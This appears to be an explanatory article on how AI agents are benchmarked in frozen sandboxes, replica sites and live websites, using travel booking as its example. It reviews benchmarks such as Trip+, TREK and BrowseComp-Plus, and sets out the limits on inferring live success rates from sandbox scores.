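# Static sandbox benchmarks and live web tasks: what agent test scores do and do not show

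## Frozen, replicated and live test environments

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act, by calling tools or operating a web browser over many steps. People use agents to look things up, fill in forms, shop and plan trips. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. Some benchmarks run on the public web. Many others run in a stored environment, such as a database of flights, a collection of saved pages or a working copy of an online shop. Results from both kinds are usually published as a percentage of tasks solved, so readers need to know which kind of environment produced a score.

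In the example used here, two people in Toronto ask an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon, leaving on 14 May, and four nights in a hotel, for at most $3,000 in total.

### The parts of a test

The agent starts with the request and some view of its environment, such as a screenshot of a travel site. The model proposes an action, such as typing "Lisbon" into a search box. The software around the model carries it out and returns the resulting page, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for dozens of steps. This software is called the harness, and it includes the prompts, tools, memory, retry rules and limits. The harness matters a good deal, so a benchmark result describes a model and a harness together. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 22 combinations of 12 language models and two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use, on the same 300 web tasks. Running Claude Sonnet 4 on all the tasks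 cost $246 in SeeAct and $1,577 in Browser-Use.

A task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a condition for success. The environment is everything the agent can observe and act on. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an environment as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O and a transition function T: S × A → S, which gives the next state for each state and action. For the Lisbon trip, the state includes the seats left on every flight, the price of every room and the contents of the shopping basket. The observation is the part of the state shown on the screen. In WebArena, T is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. On a live travel site, the same action may lead to a different state, because other customers buy seats and airlines change prices between clicks.

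The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a run succeeded. If the task is to produce text, Zhou and colleagues compare the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, they require an identical string, look for key phrases, or use a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the task is to change the site, a program checks the site's database or pages for the right change. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly. A program compares the site's stored state before and after the run, and a language model grades text answers against a written rubric.

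That division of labour follows the difference between read tasks and write tasks. A read task only finds and reports information, such as which flight and hotel fit under $3,000. A write task changes something on the site, such as an order, a booking or an application. A task's wording can obscure which kind it is. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, audited the 643 tasks of an older benchmark, *WebVoyager* (2024), and found an instruction to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre where the intent was only to find one. An agent that stopped at a good search result had done what was intended, although following the instruction literally would have meant logging in and paying. A pass on that task is therefore evidence about finding hotels, not booking them.

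### Enough evidence to grade an answer

A snapshot is a stored copy of data or pages as they stood at a particular time. A task is evidence-sufficient when the snapshot holds every fact needed to solve it, or to prove it unsolvable, and to grade the answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) required this in *BrowseComp-Plus*. Their documents had to support the whole chain of reasoning behind each answer, and they dropped questions for which annotators could not assemble the evidence.

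Real web pages often fall short of that standard. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a fixed budget for three nights at a resort. The resort's page listed a nightly rate and stated that it included a mandatory charge, but gave no information about tax. Even after reading the whole page, the agent could not know whether the stay fitted the budget. The study rates each condition in a buyer's request as determinate, indeterminate or unknown, which distinguishes a page that was read but lacked the necessary information from a page that nobody read. If a benchmark froze that resort page and asked whether the stay came in under budget, a judge would have no basis for marking yes or no correct.

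A task with no solution is a different matter. Suppose the snapshot for the Lisbon trip contains all fares and room rates with taxes included. The cheapest pair of return tickets on the right dates costs $1,900, and the cheapest four nights for two cost $1,250. Write F for the flights and H for the hotels that match the dates and the party, p for the full price and B for the budget. The task has a solution exactly when

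min p(f) over F + min p(h) over H ≤ B.

Here the left side is $3,150 and B is $3,000, so no acceptable trip exists in this world. A short program can prove this, and the correct answer is "there is no such trip." The task is evidence-sufficient even though nobody can carry it out.

Benchmark designers include such cases on purpose. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a travel-planning agent respond with a plan, a clarifying question or a statement that no solution exists. Saying that no solution exists is correct only if the requirements are clear, the user has allowed a definite answer, and the stored evidence rules out every option. In the paper's example, the traveller insists on a fixed date and a hard budget, and every feasible route costs more than the budget. WebArena also has "unachievable" tasks. In one, the agent is told to find the phone number of a shop whose site does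 not list one, and the expected answer is "N/A".

Proofs of this kind are possible in the snapshot because its designers treat the stored list of hotels as complete, so an agent can settle the matter by searching all of them. On the open web, an agent that has checked forty hotels has shown nothing about the ones it hasn't checked. Rejecting a single offer is easier, since one broken condition is enough. The page for the resort with the missing tax figure stated its cancellation rule exactly, and the agent could decline on the basis of that rule alone.

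### From recorded clicks to real checkouts

The oldest design still in wide use is the recorded action trace. In *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers demonstrated tasks on real websites while a tool saved each page and action. The dataset has 2,350 tasks from 137 sites. The agent receives the request, one saved page and the list of earlier actions, and has to predict which element to use next and whether to click it, type into it or select from it. Whatever the agent predicts, the following page is the one the human worker reached, so the agent cannot explore. Zhou and colleagues object that comparing an agent's actions with a reference sequence ignores other valid routes to the same goal. Researchers still evaluate agents on the dataset, as in *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* (2026).

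Other tests replace the website with tools. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent six tools for searching nearly four million stored records, and the agent submits a written itinerary. For the Lisbon trip, an agent in such a test would query a flight table and a hotel table without filling in a booking form. An agent has even less to operate when the test uses a fixed document collection. BrowseComp-Plus, for example, provides a search tool over 100,195 saved web documents. Frozen collections can be much larger. *CORE* (2026) evaluates agents on the BrowseComp-Plus collection and on a variant whose questions draw on a corpus of about 553 million documents.

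A replica site is a self-hosted working copy of a website, whose stored state responds to the agent's actions and which the tester can reset. WebArena (2023) established this approach. Its designers used open-source software to build a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, and filled them with data sampled from real counterparts. REAL (2025) copies 11 consumer sites, including Airbnb (as Staynb) and United Airlines (as FlyUnified), so an agent can complete a booking for a stay or a flight without making a real one. Its designers, Garg and colleagues, fixed the prices, availability and dates. They also log the agent in beforehand and leave out CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and other bot detection. The copies are on the public internet but are not live, because the designers control every fact in them. Designers used to build each replica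 by hand, but *WebAnything* (2026) presents a system that reconstructs sites automatically from their real addresses.

A live test runs on the real, public website. *WebVoyager* (2024) tested agents on 15 popular live sites and used a multimodal model (one that reads images as well as text) as judge. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which widened the range to 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Both benchmarks consist essentially of read tasks, in which the agent meets real interfaces and current prices but only reports what it finds and buys nothing. Live tasks also go stale. *WebCanvas* (2024) checked 780 Mind2Web tasks on the live web and found that 96 had expired. Akkil and colleagues counted more than 75 WebVoyager tasks with hard-coded dates, including a search for a hotel in Bali in January 2024.

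The tests closest to real use are write tasks on live sites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work through purchases and reservations on production websites but blocks the last request, which would place the order, a technique called final-request interception.

| Test world | What is fixed | What can change during a run | Can the agent alter anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
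| Recorded action traces (Mind2Web) | Pages and their order | Nothing | No |
| Stored database behind tools (TravelPlanner) | All records | Only the agent's own notes and plan | No |
| Fixed document collection (BrowseComp-Plus) | All documents | Only which documents the agent retrieves | No |
| Replica sites (WebArena, REAL) | Starting state and site software | The site's stored state, in response to actions | Yes, inside the copy |
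| Live sites, read tasks (WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web) | Task wording | Prices, stock, pages, access | Possible, but the task does not call for it |
| Live sites, write tasks (ClawBench) | Task wording and the request to block | Prices, stock, pages, access | Yes, short of the final request |

The order is only rough. Mind2Web's saved pages come from real websites and average 1,135 elements each, so in that respect they are closer to the web than a tidy replica, although the agent cannot act on them. Researchers also draw the boundaries in different places. Akkil and colleagues group cached pages and mock websites as sandboxed environments, separate from live ones. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) separates offline datasets from self-hosted sites and treats remotely hosted workplace software as a further class. For someone who wants to know about booking a trip, control over the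 state is probably the better criterion. The designers control the state in the traces, databases, document collections and replicas. Each of these is a frozen environment, a test world built on a snapshot that changes only as its designers have scripted. The state of a live site is controlled by the airline, the hotel and everyone else who is shopping that day.

### Why designers freeze the world

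The first reason is fair comparison. Suppose one agent attempts the Lisbon trip on Monday and another on Thursday, and the cheapest fare rises by $200 in between. The first may succeed at a task that has become impossible for the second. Xie and colleagues chose what they call a "static and closed sandbox" so that all agents would see the same information. WebArena avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs, unpredictable edits and configuration changes make it hard to compare systems over time. *WebChoreArena* (2025), whose tasks include collecting large amounts of information from web pages, uses WebArena's replicas because product listings and review counts on real sites change often. Failures are also harder to diagnose on live sites. SkillShift-Bench points out that content, interface and running conditions often change together there, so a drop in performance has no single identifiable cause.

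*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) provides 10 website implementations and 1,800 tasks, each with a fixed seed that makes the site respond identically to identical actions. Two runs of the same agent can still diverge, because models usually choose their outputs partly at random and the services that host them vary. A single run per task is therefore weak evidence, even in a perfectly repeatable environment.

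Test environments need to be reset between runs. If one agent books the last room in Lisbon, that room has to be available again for the next agent. WebArena comes with scripts that restore its sites to a fixed starting point, and in REAL the tester opens a page called /clear. Live hotel sites have no such reset. Cancelling a booking can cost money, and the room may go to someone else. Stored data also has practical advantages for training, where an agent makes many attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses TravelPlanner and describes its local database as having low latency and no running cost.

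Correct answers are harder to establish on the live web. With a snapshot, the designers can work out an answer, such as the cheapest valid trip, before any agent runs and have a program do the grading. *WAREX* (2025) attributes WebVoyager's use of a language model as judge to its tasks running on real websites outside the testers' control. Preparing a test with known answers takes work, though. For BrowseComp-Plus, 14 student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking evidence.

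People outside the test also need protection, because an agent's mistakes on a real site can become orders, payments and messages to strangers. A hundred complete runs of the Lisbon task would take a hundred rooms off sale, and somebody would have to pay for them or cancel them.

A frozen environment can also include conditions that change during a task. Garg and colleagues note that testers can make a replica website run out of stock or respond slowly on demand, but cannot do this with a production website. In Trip+, the simulated traveller sends follow-up messages about bad weather, closures or disrupted transport, and the agent has to revise its plan. Because the designers wrote these events in advance, every agent meets the same disruption at the same turn of the conversation.

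## What a frozen travel-planning test measures

Most of this section describes Trip+, one of the more complete frozen tests of travel planning. Chen and colleagues built it on a snapshot of 40 Chinese cities, with about 309,000 train records, 38,000 flight records and 7.2 million records of journeys within cities. The agent searches the snapshot through 11 tools, including separate tools for trains, hotels and weather. The researchers wrote 11 traveller profiles, such as a student on a budget and a three-generation family, and used them to generate 153 dialogues containing 570 user messages. A turn is one user message and the agent's response to it.

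The program that grades an itinerary reads the same snapshot as the agent. If the agent writes that a flight costs 1,075 yuan, the program can look up that flight and check the price. Chen and colleagues describe these prices as reference costs, not live fares or live inventory. Trip+ therefore tests whether the agent copied the price correctly, not whether an airline would still sell the seat at that price.

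### From request to score

In one of the published dialogues, a couple plans to fly from Beijing to Shenzhen on 14 July 2026 and return on 17 July. They want one room in the city's highest-rated hotel, a visit to Nantou Ancient City, a meal near its museum, and a total cost between 5,400 and 7,200 yuan. In their second message, they ask to add Xianhu Botanical Garden on day three and keep every earlier requirement.

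The agent sees the messages, its own earlier replies, a description of the travellers and whatever its tools return. It does not see the hidden state, which is the answer key for the turn:

s_t = (m_t, H_t, Q_t, E_t).

Here m is the kind of response the agent should give, and H is the set of hard constraints, such as dates and budget. Q is the set of soft preferences that follow from the traveller's profile, such as a slow pace, and E is the set of conditions such as rain or a closed attraction. Chen and colleagues fix this state first and then generate a user message that expresses it. They discard any message that omits a required detail or reveals part of the answer key.

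The agent must now respond with a plan, a clarifying question or a statement that no solution exists. A plan is the default. A question is right when something essential is missing, as when the user writes "change the restaurant" without naming a day or a meal. The request for the botanical garden is complete, so the expected response is a plan. An agent that asks a question here fails the turn's response-mode check, and the program does not grade an itinerary.

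If the agent does return a plan, it must be a timetable with times, places and costs. The program runs a series of pass-or-fail checks in three groups. Structure covers matters such as a hotel for every night and a route that returns home. Evidence covers whether the hotels, restaurants and trains exist in the snapshot. Operability covers opening hours, transfer times and the addition of costs. The program takes the share of checks passed in each group and averages the three shares:

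feasibility = (structure + evidence + operability) / 3.

The hard-constraint score is the share of the user's explicit requirements that the plan meets. Soft preferences are scored on a graded scale. For a traveller who wants a relaxed trip, a plan earns 1 point if its busiest day has three attractions or fewer, 0.5 if it has four, and 0 if it has five or more. The agent has access to the traveller's preference for a relaxed pace but not to these thresholds.

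Four language models, each in the role of the traveller, then rate the itinerary activity by activity. They rate physical comfort, exposure to weather and crowds, the schedule, the budget and the match with the traveller's interests, each from 1 to 5. The researchers subtract 1 from each model's mean rating and divide by 4 to get a score between 0 and 1, then use the median of the four scores.

The plan published for the couple in Shenzhen helps explain why anyone would add this last step. It includes the garden on day three, costs 6,554.9 yuan and adds up correctly. But the couple would eat four of their six meals at the same porridge shop, once after a 74-minute taxi ride from the coast, and would wait almost six hours at the airport before their flight home. Checks on budgets and opening hours do not catch such problems.

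### Adding and removing requests

Users change their minds, so the answer key has to change too. Trip+ updates the hard constraints with a simple rule:

H_t = (H_{t−1} ∪ Δ_t⁺) \ Δ_t⁻.

The constraints at each turn are those from the previous turn, plus the new ones (Δ⁺), minus those the user has cancelled or replaced (Δ⁻). The user doesn't have to repeat a constraint for it to stay in force. Soft preferences and environmental conditions are updated the same way.

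The record of the Shenzhen dialogue lists six hard constraints after the first message: the dates, one room, return flights, the highest-rated hotel, the meal near the museum and the budget. The second message adds the garden, which makes seven. If the couple then sent a third message lowering their maximum budget to 6,500 yuan, the new budget would replace the old one. There would still be seven constraints, one new and six from earlier messages.

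Chen and colleagues score these two groups separately. Request fulfilment is the share of new or revised items that the plan satisfies, and intent preservation is the share of older items that it still satisfies. If only hard constraints count, three possible replies to the third message would score as follows.

| Agent's reply | Request fulfilment | Intent preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the old plan again, at 6,554.9 yuan | 0/1 | 6/6 |
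| Drops the garden, saving over 100 yuan in taxi fares | 1/1 | 5/6 |
| Drops the trip to the coast, which the couple had not requested, and saves about 170 yuan | 1/1 | 6/6 |

A single score for "followed the latest instruction" would be the same for the second and third replies, even though the couple would lose something they had asked for one message earlier if they got the second.

### Reading the Trip+ results

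Chen and colleagues tested 18 models, all from early 2026 or before. Five of them illustrate how the measures can diverge.

| Model | Right response mode | Request fulfilment | Intent preservation | Feasibility | Hard constraints | Simulated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
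| Gemma 4 31B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Gemini's feasibility score of 0.88 is the average pass rate over checks, not the share of plans without faults. For example, a plan with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent checks has an expected pass rate of 0.95, but it passes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The distinction matters because a single fault, such as a missed connection, can ruin a trip even if the plan passes every other check.

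The feasibility and hard-constraint scores are also subject to a selection effect, because the program computes them only for turns on which a plan was expected and the agent produced one. Qwen3.5-122B chose the right kind of response on only a third of turns, yet its feasibility score is close to that of models that were right far more often. Readers therefore need to consider the plan-quality columns together with the response-mode column.

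The simulated traveller's scores are harder to interpret. Gemini's 0.51 corresponds to about 3 on the original five-point scale, which the rubric describes as acceptable with visible trade-offs. But all 18 models scored between 0.48 and 0.52, while their feasibility scores ran from 0.43 to 0.88. Qwen3.6-35B had the lowest feasibility score but a slightly higher simulated-traveller score than Gemini. Either every model plans equally tiring trips or the measure is too coarse to separate them. Chen and colleagues had people check a sample of the ratings, and 93% were consistent with the itinerary and the rubric. That result is reassuring about the models' explanations, but it doesn't show whether real travellers would have felt the same. The rule-based scores do support the general complaint about tiring trips. Gemini scored only 0.39 for comfort and pace, and 99% of its valid plans had some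 problem such as a crowded day or too little rest.

The results from dialogues with disruptions are the most useful for judging an assistant. Gemini chose the right response mode on 90% of turns in these dialogues, but scored only 0.60 on request fulfilment and 0.77 on intent preservation. So it generally recognised that it should produce a new plan, but the plan often failed to deal with the disruption or broke an earlier commitment. The user also announced each disruption, so the agent didn't have to detect it.

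Gemini's scores also varied by type of constraint. It scored at least 0.95 on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but 0.84 on restaurants, 0.82 on transport and 0.81 on attractions, where the agent has to fit specific choices into a timetable. Request fulfilment was lowest, at 0.41, when the third message in a long dialogue was ambiguous and many requirements had accumulated.

### Plans that must pass every check

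TravelPlanner, the 2024 benchmark with six search tools, is an ancestor of these tests. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early agent based on GPT-4-Turbo produced a fully acceptable plan for only 0.6% of TravelPlanner's tasks. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites pass rates above 97% for systems that have since handed the constraints to a symbolic solver, a program that searches systematically for a combination satisfying all of them. Because the task is frozen, a system that has the complete tables and has translated the request correctly only has to solve a well-defined search problem, which software has long been good at.

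TREK scores plans more strictly and tests more recent models. Its synthetic world consists of 212,530 mutually consistent, script-generated records of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. Of its 800 tasks, 533 have a solution and 267 do not. In the headline figure, a plan counts as a success only if it gets full marks on every applicable measure. TREK also uses no language models as judges. Its agents submit structured plans directly, whereas in TravelPlanner, GPT-4-Turbo first converts the agent's written itinerary into a structured form for the checking program, and an error in that conversion could change the score.

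Scoring is all-or-nothing, so Qi and colleagues supply a reference answer for every task to show that full marks are possible. These answers score 100% when run through the same program. Fifteen annotators rated the reference itineraries 4.25 out of 5 on average for realism and practicality.

The impossible tasks come in three kinds, with 89 of each. Some requests name a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist in any of the required cities. Others require a direct flight between two cities when the database has no such flight. The rest set a budget below the trip's lowest possible cost. To set that budget, the researchers calculate a cost floor using the grading program's cost model and multiply it by a number between 0.55 and 0.92.

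To pass, an agent that refuses a request must also give the right cause, which the grading program recomputes from the request and the database. An agent that cites the budget when the real problem is a missing flight gets no credit. The distinction matters to the user, who might solve a budget problem by spending more but a missing flight by accepting a stopover.

GPT-5.6, the strongest of the 15 models tested in July 2026, correctly diagnosed 97.0% of the impossible tasks but produced a perfect plan for only 46.2% of the possible ones. The median across models was 6.6% for perfect plans, and the weakest model produced none. Recognising an impossible trip and planning a possible one are evidently different skills, since DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnosed 91.0% of the impossible tasks but solved only 4.9% of the possible ones.

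The 46.2% is best read as the rate of perfect plans under TREK's rules, which include needs that the request doesn't state. If a request mentions a type of traveller, such as "elderly travelers", the program checks whether the booked hotels and attractions have suitable facilities. For elderly travellers, it looks for hotel features such as lifts and grab bars. GPT-5.6 met these unstated needs in full on 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, but passed every other measure on at least 86.7% of the relevant tasks. Anticipating that an older guest may need a lift is a real part of planning a trip, but Qi and colleagues chose the exact lists of facilities and acknowledge that others might contest them. A plan could meet every explicit request and still fail because a hotel lacked one listed facility. Qi and colleagues also limit their claim to planning in a fixed world and exclude real-time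 booking.

### Cached replies from real tools

For GroupTravelBench, Cheng and colleagues stored 253,533 replies from ten production travel tools, including map, train and flight searches, so that agents could be tested without contacting the services again. Each of the 650 tasks has two to six travellers, mostly played by language models, with private and sometimes conflicting preferences. The agent has to learn these preferences in a group chat and then write one itinerary for the group.

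A store of replies is less complete than a database because it covers only searches already made. When the agent calls a tool, the system looks for a stored call with exactly the same arguments. A slightly different search radius or one more decimal place in the coordinates prevents a match. When there is no match, the system gives the eight most similar stored calls to a language model as examples, and the model writes a plausible reply. The agent receives this invented reply in the same format as a real one.

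Calls often match no stored reply, and a language model writes one instead. Cheng and colleagues report figures for four models, whose calls matched a stored reply between 37.7% and 66.8% of the time. GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate, so a language model wrote more than 60% of the replies it received.

For those calls, the snapshot no longer contains the evidence needed to grade the answer. Suppose the agent searches for a flight to Shenzhen and the simulator invents one at a convenient time. If the agent puts this flight in its itinerary, it has used its tools properly. The flight would also pass the judge's test for made-up information, which is whether each price, place and time can be traced to a tool's reply. The benchmark can still measure how well an agent works with the information it is given, but a successful itinerary may include transport that does not exist.

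Cheng and colleagues checked the effect of the invented replies by running the same four models with access to the live services. The average of the four percentage measures changed by at most 0.55 points. But the live runs also checked the store first and called the real service only after a miss. The comparison therefore suggests that invented replies can adequately replace real ones in computing these scores, but it does not show whether the stored prices had gone out of date, since both sets of runs used them.

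No model did well on the strictest measure, which requires an itinerary to pass nine checks on matters such as hotels, opening hours and transport. The best score was 12%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which led on most other measures, scored 8%. By far the most common fault was a missing journey within a city, such as one between a hotel and a restaurant. A group of friends could often fill such a gap by calling a taxi, so these scores probably understate how many of the plans people could use. The omissions would still matter to software that had to carry out every step.

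### Separating search errors from reasoning errors

When an agent gives a wrong answer, it may have missed the necessary information or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In the Lisbon example, an agent might recommend an expensive hotel because its search did not return the cheaper one, or because it saw both and chose badly. A fixed collection of pages makes it possible to tell which happened. This is difficult on the live web, where nobody has a complete list of the relevant pages.

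Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Trip+) designed BrowseComp-Plus for this purpose. It has 830 difficult questions, and annotators marked the documents that contain the evidence for each answer. An average question has about six such documents. It also has about 76 distractors, which the researchers collected by searching the web for parts of the question. They report each agent's accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly, and its recall, the share of the marked evidence that its searches returned.

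They could then change the search tool while keeping the model, questions and documents the same. With BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, GPT-5 had a recall of 61.7% and an accuracy of 55.9%. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which represents texts as vectors to match similar meanings, recall rose to 79.0% and accuracy to 70.1%. The 14-percentage-point gain in accuracy came from better search, but if a live test had reported only the final score, readers could easily have credited the gain to a better model. With the same change, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 15.5% to 36.1%. These models are from 2025, and their scores are now useful as an illustration of the method.

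Finding the rate of reasoning errors requires checking each question individually. Subtracting accuracy from recall does not give this rate, because recall is averaged over documents and accuracy over questions. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory systems for agents, sorts answers by whether the system found all the evidence and answered correctly, found it all and answered incorrectly, or missed some of it. Even when the systems had all the evidence, they answered roughly four in five questions incorrectly, and better search would not have prevented those errors.

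The harness can blur the distinction. The search tool in the original BrowseComp-Plus experiments returned five documents at a time and cut each to its first 512 tokens, a few hundred words, although the average document has more than 5,000 words. For 13.5% of the questions, this removed the answer from every document known to contain it. An agent might thus retrieve the right document without seeing the relevant passage, and its failure would look like bad reasoning. *Jais 3*, a November 2026 report on a family of Arabic-centric models, uses a setup with a second tool that opens a document in full. Configuration also affects comparisons between search methods. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found that BM25 can retrieve most of the useful material when it is well configured and returns enough results, so the older figures may understate how well keyword search works.

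Freezing the collection also changed which questions were in the test. Chen and colleagues started with the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a live benchmark. They dropped those that lacked adequate evidence and another 137 because software could not retrieve at least one of the cited pages. The test therefore underrepresents pages that are hard for software to read, which an agent on the open web would have to handle.

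### The abilities that frozen tests measure

Taken together, these benchmarks give usable measurements of five abilities.

- Finding stored facts. Recall in BrowseComp-Plus measures this most directly. For travel, TREK has a truthfulness score, which drops to zero if even one flight, hotel, attraction or car in the plan is absent from the database. GPT-5.6 passed on 94.9% of tasks.
- Satisfying constraints. The hard-constraint score in Trip+ gives the average share of explicit requirements met. TREK's rate of perfect plans is the better guide when a single failure would spoil the trip, with the reservation about its lists of facilities.
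- Arithmetic. One of the operability checks in Trip+ tests whether the agent has added up its costs correctly. TREK's budget score instead prices the agent's choices from the database. A plan within budget scores 1, and one that overspends by a fraction x scores e^(−4x), so going 25% over budget leaves a score of 0.37.
- Keeping earlier requests. Intent preservation in Trip+ measures this. It has to be read beside request fulfilment, because an agent could preserve every old commitment by ignoring the new message.
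- Recognising infeasibility. The best measure is the share of TREK's 267 impossible tasks for which the agent names the correct cause. Response-mode accuracy in Trip+ is less specific, since it combines these cases with ordinary planning and requests for clarification.

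## When a sandbox score supports a claim about live use

Suppose an agent completes 90% of the bookings in a frozen copy of a travel site, and its developer wants to tell customers that it will complete about 90% of theirs. The developer is inferring that an agent's success rate on real sites will be about the same as its sandbox score.

The score alone does not establish this. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write such inferences as

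M(F) ∧ A → I.

The measured scores of a set of models, together with some assumptions, imply a conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss benchmarks for prediction models, such as image classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to agents. Three assumptions are enough to support the modest conclusion that an agent would do about as well on more tasks of the same kind: the test tasks are independent of the model (for instance, its developers did not train it on them), they are a random sample from the same population as the new tasks, and there are enough of them. The second assumption may hold for further trips generated from the same stored data. It fails for next week's customers, because they will use live sites, where hotels sell out and sites ask for a code sent by text message.

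Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it requires, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. How much it must be narrowed depends on the kind of claim.

### Level, ranking and single-ability claims

A level claim is about how often an agent succeeds, such as "it completes 80% of bookings". It needs a test that contains the difficulties of live use in roughly the right proportions. A replica booking site where rooms sell out in 2% of tasks will give the wrong success rate if customers find rooms sold out 20% of the time. The customers' agent also needs the same harness as the tested one, and "success" has to mean the same thing in the test and in live use.

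A ranking claim, such as "agent A does better than agent B", can still be correct if errors in the sandbox scores affect both agents equally. If live conditions lower every agent's score by 20 percentage points, the sandbox scores are too high but still in the right order. The order may be wrong when a live condition affects agents differently, for example when a site blocks one agent more often than the other.

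Some evidence suggests that agents' rankings hold up better than their scores. For eight benchmarks, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used agents' results on a subset of tasks to predict their results on the full set. With the best methods of choosing the subset, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was at least 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Predictions of the scores were less reliable, explaining 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest setting but 65% when the agents used a harness missing from the earlier data. For Online-Mind2Web, predictions for an unfamiliar harness were worse than guessing the average score for every agent. Some of the agreement in rankings was inevitable, though, because the subset's results also counted towards the full score.

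Predicting results on new tasks is a harder test for a sandbox score. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. On the planning track, hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones, but the ranking of the 20 teams partly carried over, with a rank correlation of 0.69. On the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.64 to 0.45, so that result shows very little. The paper proposes ranking agents by predictive validity, meaning how well their position in a test predicts their position under new conditions. These results support treating scores and rankings separately, but the public and hidden results both come from test environments, so they leave open how well a ranking carries over to a live site.

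A claim about a single ability is narrower, for example "given complete prices, the agent adds up the cost of a trip correctly". Supporting it requires tasks that isolate the ability, as well as some reason to think the ability works the same way on live sites. Arithmetic probably does, but finding the cheapest room may not, because a live site may not show a fee until checkout.

An overall score can be a poor guide to specific abilities. On the ten replica sites in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the small agents UI-TARS and GUI-Owl had similar success rates, 37.1% and 34.4%. UI-TARS found the right item more often (49.2% of tasks against 43.3%), but GUI-Owl was more likely to finish the task once it had found the item (78.6% against 73.9%). Someone who needed an agent only for the last steps of a booking might do better with GUI-Owl, despite its lower overall score.

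### A bound on live success

Simple arithmetic shows how much a level claim leaves open. Let q be the share of live episodes that meet a condition absent from the snapshot, such as a room that sells out during the search. Assume that the agent succeeds at its sandbox rate s on all other episodes, and write u for its unknown success rate on the new ones. Then

live success = (1 − q)s + qu.

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, live success lies between (1 − q)s and (1 − q)s + q. If, for example, s = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the agent succeeds on 90% of the ordinary 70% of episodes, which contributes 0.63. The other 30% contributes between 0 and 0.30, so live success lies between 0.63 and 0.93.

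The width of this range is q, whatever the score and however many sandbox tasks are run. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, and with 10,000 tasks this falls to 0.003. The developer then knows s precisely but still knows nothing about u, because none of the runs included the missing conditions. Econometricians call this an identification problem. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that such problems persist however large the sample becomes, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) treats them as fundamentally different from the problems of small samples.

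Only assumptions or new evidence about u can narrow the range.

| What the developer knows or assumes about the other 30% of episodes | Live success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 to 0.93 |
| The agent does no better than in the sandbox | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| The agent succeeds on between 20% and 70% of them | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| The agent succeeds at exactly the sandbox rate | 0.90 |

The last row is the developer's original inference, which assumes that a vanished room or an unexpected login does not affect the agent's chance of success. Manski calls extrapolation from untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation", and this looks like a fair example. The third row is more credible if the 20% and 70% come from live trials.

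Worst-case bounds can be too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried them in 1953 for surveys with missing data and abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. A range from 0.63 to 0.93 is too wide to decide whether to launch a booking service. The bounds are more useful when q is small. If only 2% of episodes meet a new condition, live success lies between about 0.88 and 0.90, so the sandbox score is a good estimate.

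However, the developer has to estimate q from live use, and q may depend on the agent. Rooms have more time to sell out when the agent is slow, and a fast agent may look more like a bot. The bound also holds only if the agent succeeds as often in ordinary live episodes as it does in the sandbox. If its true success rate in those episodes is 0.8, because real pages are more cluttered than the replica's, the range drops to 0.56 to 0.86.

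The same reasoning applies to rankings. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 and agent B 0.8, and both meet new conditions in 30% of live episodes (q = 0.3). A's advantage on the other episodes gives it an overall lead of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. B overtakes A if its success rate under the new conditions is more than 0.07 / 0.3, or about 23 percentage points, higher than A's. The sandbox scores alone rule out a reversal only if they differ by more than q / (1 − q), about 43 points here. Most gaps between leading agents are much smaller, so a claim about their order on live sites also needs evidence about the new conditions.

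### From a sound plan to a confirmed booking

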